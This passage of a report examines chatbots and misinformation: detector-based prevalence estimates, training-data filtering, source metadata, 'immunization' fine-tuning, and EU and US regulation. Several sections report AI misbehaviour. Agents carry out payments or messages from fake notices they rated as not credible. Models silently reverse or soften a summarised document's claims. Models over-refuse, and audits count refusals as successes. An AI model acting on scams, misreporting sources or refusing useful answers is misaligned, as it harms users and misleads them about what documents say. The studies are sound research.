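prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the lenient detector, the estimated share of false claims is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%. For the strict detector, it is 0.0079 / 0.395, also 2%.

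The correction fixes the total but does not show which flags are wrong. Three-quarters of the lenient detector's flags mark true claims as false. In a benchmark where half the claims are false, 94% of its flags would be correct. A detector can therefore look excellent in testing and still be a poor basis for deleting posts.

The formula gives a wrong estimate if the error rates are wrong for the claims being counted. If the lenient detector's specificity were really 97%, it would flag 454 claims, and a researcher who still assumed 95% would get a prevalence of −0.6%, which is impossible. If it were really 94%, the same assumption would give 3.3%. He and colleagues found that models are less accurate on claims that they cannot check from memory, so error rates from an old benchmark may not hold for this week's news. It is safer to have people check a random sample of the claims being counted,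 including some that the detector did not flag.

A detector that hardly distinguishes true from false is useless for estimating how many claims are false, even if its error rates are known exactly, because the denominator is then close to zero. Barkett and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 caught 1.05% of lies and accepted 99.75% of true statements, which makes the denominator 0.008 (0.0105 − 0.0025). If such a detector flagged 27 of 10,000 claims, the estimated share of false claims would be 2.5%, and ten more flags would raise it to 15%.

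The formula also assumes that every claim is either true or false. A researcher counting falsehoods in the first days of a war would have to report unsettled claims separately, because they could easily outnumber the claims already known to be false.

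## Ways to reduce repeated falsehoods, and their costs

Developers can counter a false claim when they choose training text, when they train the model to answer, when the chatbot searches, and after a user reads the answer. Every remedy also removes some accurate text or blocks some useful answers, and researchers have usually measured the benefit more carefully than the loss.

### Auditing and filtering the training text

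DFRLab recommends auditing Common Crawl and similar archives so that developers can remove harmful material before training. Smaller developers and makers of open-weight models would gain most, because they rely more on public crawls and are less likely to filter them strictly. One group could find the propaganda sites and publish their addresses for all developers to use.

A domain filter deletes every page from a listed site. It takes little computing power because the software only reads each page's address, but it misses copies on other sites, where most of the Chinese state text in CulturaX was found. It also deletes any accurate reporting on the listed sites. Removing all government-controlled outlets from FineWeb-2 would delete about a tenth of its Uyghur text, which could make a model worse at Uyghur in general.

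A claim filter would look for a false statement wherever it appears by comparing each page with a database of debunked claims. As with "vegetative electron microscopy", a crude filter would also delete the pages that expose the error. A filter like the lenient detector in the earlier example would also raise false alarms, deleting about three accurate pages for every false one.

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*: a model that has never seen a falsehood has not learned to reject it. That could matter when a chatbot later finds the same falsehood in a search. The worry is reasonable, but they did not test it by training a model on filtered text.

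### Attaching source addresses to documents

A developer can also keep doubtful pages in the training data and label each one with its source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's domain name before its text, so that a Wikipedia article began with "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss counted only the document's tokens, so the model was not trained to predict the domain name.

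The addresses appeared during the first 90% of training. For the last 10%, the model trained on documents without them, so that it would also work on prompts that contain no address. A model that saw addresses throughout training averaged only 50.3% on ten tests when prompted without them. A model that had the final phase averaged 56.7%, and one trained in the usual way averaged 55.7%.

The main benefit was that the model needed less training text. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did as well on average after 160 billion tokens as an ordinary one did after 240 billion. Starting a prompt with a web address could also steer the model. On a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia website's address and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's. Starting with Wikipedia's address made toxic text several times less likely.

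Gao and colleagues tested truthfulness only with TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. They trained each model once, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size on 817 questions. An ordinary model reached 37.8% with more text and, separately, with better-selected text, so most of the gain did not depend on addresses.

The model also probably didn't use the addresses as signs of reliability. When the researchers replaced each domain with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7%. The model could still have learned that documents under one string were more useful than those under another, but it couldn't have applied anything it had read about Wikipedia or RT. The researchers also didn't test whether a model is less likely to repeat a claim it has read on an unreliable site. Slocum and colleagues' finding that naming experts made no difference to planted claims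 is not encouraging.

The method takes almost no extra computing and deletes nothing. But anyone can type a trusted address into a prompt or a web page, so a chatbot that relied on addresses would have to get them from its search software.

### Training on labelled falsehoods

Raza and colleagues propose "model immunization" instead of filtering. This means fine-tuning a model on false claims that are labelled as false and paired with corrections. They mixed 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science, taken from fact-checking sources, with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so false claims made up 5% of the examples.

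They then tested four open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 200 false claims that were not in the training data. The average share of claims the models rejected rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. TruthfulQA scores rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by only half a point.

But none of the 200 claims was true, so a model that called everything false would have scored 100%. The claims in the training data were all false too, so a model could have learned to distrust anything that looks like a claim. This habit may also explain part of the TruthfulQA gain, since denials score well on that test. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that an immunized model might refuse to discuss vaccines at all, but they leave measuring this for later work.

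Training on more falsehoods brought diminishing returns. When Raza and colleagues raised the share of false claims from 10% to 20% for one Mistral model, rejections rose only from 83.5% to 85.0%, while the general knowledge score fell to 3.2 points below that of the same model without this training. Protection also weakened on new subjects. A model trained only on health falsehoods rejected 84.2% of false health claims but 61.8% of political ones. Developers would therefore have to keep adding new rumours to the training data, and someone would have to fact-check each one first.

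### Models that act on notices they distrust

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of the trade-off, using models that can take actions as well as answer questions. They wrote 196 false notices from fictional organisations, such as a demand for payment or a changed meeting place, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same organisation. A model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked it to do what the notice required, using simulated tools for payments, messages, web forms and calendars.

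The ratings did little to restrain the models. The five models still carried out between 27% and 99% of the requests in false notices they had rated 3 or lower. Rewriting notices to look more like scams lowered the average rating by almost a full point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. Asking for a rating did help somewhat. When the researchers left that step out, harmful actions rose by 15 points on average.

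The researchers then tried a short warning about misinformation. The table shows how often each model acted on false and legitimate notices with and without the warning.

| Model | False notices, without and with warning | Legitimate notices, without and with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75%, 53% | 96%, 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83%, 79% | 99%, 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99%, 97% | 100%, 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72%, 52% | 99%, 92% |
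| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29%, 7% | 89%, 48% |

For Gemini, the warning prevented 22 harmful actions per 100 false notices and blocked 41 legitimate actions per 100 legitimate notices. Most notices that an assistant handles are presumably legitimate. If one in 100 were false, the warning would block about 185 legitimate actions for each harmful one it prevented. That trade-off might be acceptable for bank transfers but hardly for calendar entries. Longer warnings that also gave examples of misleading notices and refuted them worked no better than the plain warning.

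Some of the failures are excusable. More than half of the false notices concerned schedules, places or procedures that the model could not check, and the user had asked it to act. Gemini refused every false request for a password or payment, and all its harmful actions were responses to the notices it could not check.

Fine-tuning worked better than the warning. Kanaan and colleagues trained two of the models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 legitimate ones paired with the correct actions, then tested them on 204 real scams and false claims. Harmful actions fell from 77.5% to 27.3% for Llama and from 86.8% to 15.5% for the smaller Gemma. Llama still handled 96.6% of legitimate requests correctly, but Gemma's rate fell from 97.5% to 83.9%.

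The benefit was smaller when the models did not have to rate the notices first. Llama acted on 70.9% of the attacks, and its results varied so much between training runs that the improvement could be chance. Gemma acted on 43.8% but handled 99% of legitimate requests correctly, which may be the better balance. Models trained only on legitimate notices acted on attacks more often than before, in over 97% of cases, so a developer who trains an assistant only to be useful may weaken its defences.

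### Models that change what a document says

A model that resists false claims may also misreport them. A fact-checker who asks for a summary of a propaganda article needs to know what the article asserts, and a doctor needs a patient's symptoms as the patient described them. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair had the same form and wording except for the main claim, which agreed with what the model had learned in one and contradicted it in the other. They calculated

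gap = faithful share for agreeing documents − faithful share for contradicting documents

A summary was faithful if it reported the claim as the document made it. It could also include a separate note that the claim is false. Changing "confirmed" to "alleges", refusing, or reporting the opposite counted as a failure.

All 22 models and training versions had a gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and faithfully summarised only 66.7% of the contradicting documents. On sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude mostly failed by refusing, which users can see, although the paper's subtitle says that models "silently override" their task. Claude reversed a document's claim in only 1.3% of cases. One version of the open model Tulu 3 did so in 46.9%, which would mislead readers about what the document said.

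The same Tulu model had reversed only 6.2% of the claims before the training stage that teaches a model to prefer some answers over others. Zahraei and colleagues partly blame safety training for the increase. When they trained their own models without safety examples, the share of faithful summaries of sensitive documents rose by 7.5 points, but the overall gap only shrank from 21.8 to 20.2 points, and the model's safety score dropped from 80.1 to 48.4. Safety examples therefore explain only a small part of the overall gap, and removing them would not be worth the loss of safety.

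The problem was milder on real text. Seven models summarised 328 health misinformation posts and reversed the claim in only two of 4,592 answers. When simply asked for a summary, each model still failed on 37% to 46% of the posts, but most of these failures involved only softening the wording. The measure is probably too strict here, since writing that an anonymous post "claims" something is arguably better reporting than repeating it as fact.

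Telling models to stick to the document helped most of them but made five of 15 worse. One of the five, a Gemma model, had often added a separate note of disagreement, but the instruction forbade adding any opinion. Changing the training examples so that faithful summaries were preferred cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. A separate note also seems the best format for a chatbot, since the user learns both what the document says and that it is wrong.

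### Rewarding "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise wrong answers more than "I don't know" would reduce invented facts, but users would also lose some correct answers. Suppose a model has 95% confidence in its answers to 60 questions and 60% confidence in its answers to another 40, and that its confidence matches its accuracy. If it answers everything, it gets 81 right and 19 wrong. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, it gets 57 right and three wrong, avoiding 16 errors but withholding 24 correct answers. That trade is worthwhile for questions about drug doses, where errors can be dangerous, but not for pub quizzes.

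Audits can hide this loss by counting refusals as successes. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* gives the figures for an early NewsGuard audit with 570 prompts. The audit counted 389 answers as free of misinformation, but 144 of those, more than a third, were refusals, which gave users no information when a debunk would have helped.

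Refusing to answer can also be a way to censor. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, describes asking three Chinese chatbots about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in detention. None gave any information, and one suggested changing the subject. A chatbot that declines to answer should at least say whether it found no evidence, found only weak evidence or is not allowed to.

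### Checking sources at answer time

A chatbot with search can name its source, look for independent confirmation and warn when coverage is thin. Claude's answer about the village of Volnoye did all three. The drawback is that the answer gets longer, so the warning has to come early.

Software that requires independent confirmation needs a way to identify which sources are independent. It could group pages that share long passages and count each group as one source, so dozens of Pravda copies would count only once. Rewriting the copies with AI would defeat that check, because they would no longer share long passages. Strictly requiring confirmation would also suppress true stories that only one reporter has, including the first article about a real problem with Eastmere's water.

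Cheaper measures have helped less than their designers hoped. Prompting a model to consider a source's reliability only slightly improved its ability to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. DFRLab suggests blocking propaganda domains when a chatbot searches, but when the Global Disinformation Index tested a blocklist on Claude, it removed the sites without measurably improving accuracy.

### Correcting people who already believe a claim

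A company can fix a search answer within days, as Google did with the hot-dog title, but people who read the earlier answer don't hear about the correction. But chatbots can argue with people who already believe something false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation.

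Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later. Most participants still leaned towards the theory, but this is a large drop for beliefs that many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly change. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

Later experiments suggest that the evidence was what persuaded people. Boissin and colleagues repeated the method in 2025 with 955 people and found no significant difference between those who thought they were talking to an AI and those who thought they were talking to a human expert. But in a 2026 study by Costello and others, GPT-4o was about as persuasive when told to argue for a conspiracy theory as when told to argue against one. Telling it to use only accurate information made its arguments for conspiracies much less persuasive.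 The participants in all these studies had agreed to talk, which committed believers may not do outside a study.

### Who writes the lists

Filters, exclusion lists and immunization all need somebody to decide which sources or claims are bad. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how, in Ukraine, civil society groups publish "White Lists" of accurate outlets and government bodies keep lists of outlets with clear ties to the Kremlin. A developer that trained only on approved outlets would exclude more propaganda than one that used a blocklist, but it would also lose honest new outlets and small local papers that nobody has assessed.

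Political bias is harder to notice in a training filter than in a search result. A user can see that a chatbot never cites a certain newspaper, but not that its developer removed the paper's archive from the training data. Developers could reduce suspicion by publishing their criteria and lists of excluded sites, and by letting outlets appeal. Publishing the lists would also show propagandists which domains to abandon, though they already change domains often.

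### EU sanctions and the test by Reporters Without Borders

The EU banned RT and Sputnik soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and later banned other outlets. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, reports that the EU justified the bans as a response to propaganda used as a tool of aggression. According to the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, the European Commission clarified in May 2024 that the bans also forbid search engines from making the outlets' content available in the EU. By July 2024, the banned outlets included RIA Novosti, one of the agencies whose articles the Pravda network republishes at other web addresses.

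In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from sanctioned outlets. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that the three chatbots in its title supplied summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts without consistently mentioning the sanctions. Gemini and Vibe (the current name of Mistral's chatbot) resisted at first but complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) adds that some chatbots supplied such material even after reading web pages that said the outlets were under sanctions.

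The investigation is good evidence that companies are not enforcing the ban, and Meta AI's example shows that they could. It provides little evidence that chatbots mislead people, because the testers asked for these outlets by name, and someone who requests RT's headlines knows where they come from. The traffic also seems modest. Espreso, a Ukrainian broadcaster, reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025, a small part of the large outlets' audience. That count excludes people who read a summary without clicking.

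OpenAI said it would look more closely at the findings. Reporters Without Borders wants the Commission to investigate whether OpenAI is failing in its duty to limit disinformation risks, and to begin proceedings against the other companies.

### The Digital Services Act and the AI Act

The duty that Reporters Without Borders refers to comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brought it under the law's strictest rules (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reports that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, so it is too early to judge the effect.

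Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks to matters such as elections and public health, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The law does not make false statements illegal in general. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users, more than three times the law's threshold of 45 million. It is unclear how far the duties reach when ChatGPT repeats a falsehood without searching the web.

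The AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, is mostly about disclosure and does not require a chatbot's answers to be true. Chatbots must tell people that they are machines, and developers must mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it. Developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template for this summary includes a list of the most heavily used 10% of the domains a developer has crawled. But developers can usually just name a public dataset, so a company that took Pravda pages from Common Crawl might never have to mention them.

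### The American approach and free expression

The First Amendment prevents American governments from punishing most false speech merely because it is false, so the United States has no equivalent of the EU's media bans for chatbots. Instead, President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Officials must also judge what is true or biased under this order, but only for the government's own purchases.

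The Trump administration treats some European efforts against disinformation as censorship. In December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including the head of the Global Disinformation Index. It accused them of pressing American platforms to suppress opinions.

Opponents of the European rules argue that adults should be free to read enemy propaganda and judge it themselves, and that journalists and historians have to read it. A later government could also use the power to ban outlets against its critics. Vague duties to reduce "risks" tend to make companies block lawful speech, because they face large fines for doing too little and none for refusing too much.

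RT's French branch argued in court that the ban violated its freedom of expression, and lost. In *RT France v Council* (2022), the EU's General Court held that the ban was a proportionate limit on expression, partly because it was temporary and left RT's staff free to do research and interviews. Defenders of the Digital Services Act add that it requires companies to assess risks to free expression along with other risks, and that it regulates how companies manage risks rather than which opinions they may carry.

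The court's reasoning has weakened because the EU has kept renewing a ban that was originally due to expire in July 2022. The ban is also a limited way to make chatbots more accurate, because the same stories reach them through unlisted sites. A label stating who controls an outlet and that it is under sanctions would inform users without stopping them from reading it. But under the Commission's interpretation of the ban, a search engine that showed RT's articles with such a label would still be breaking the law.
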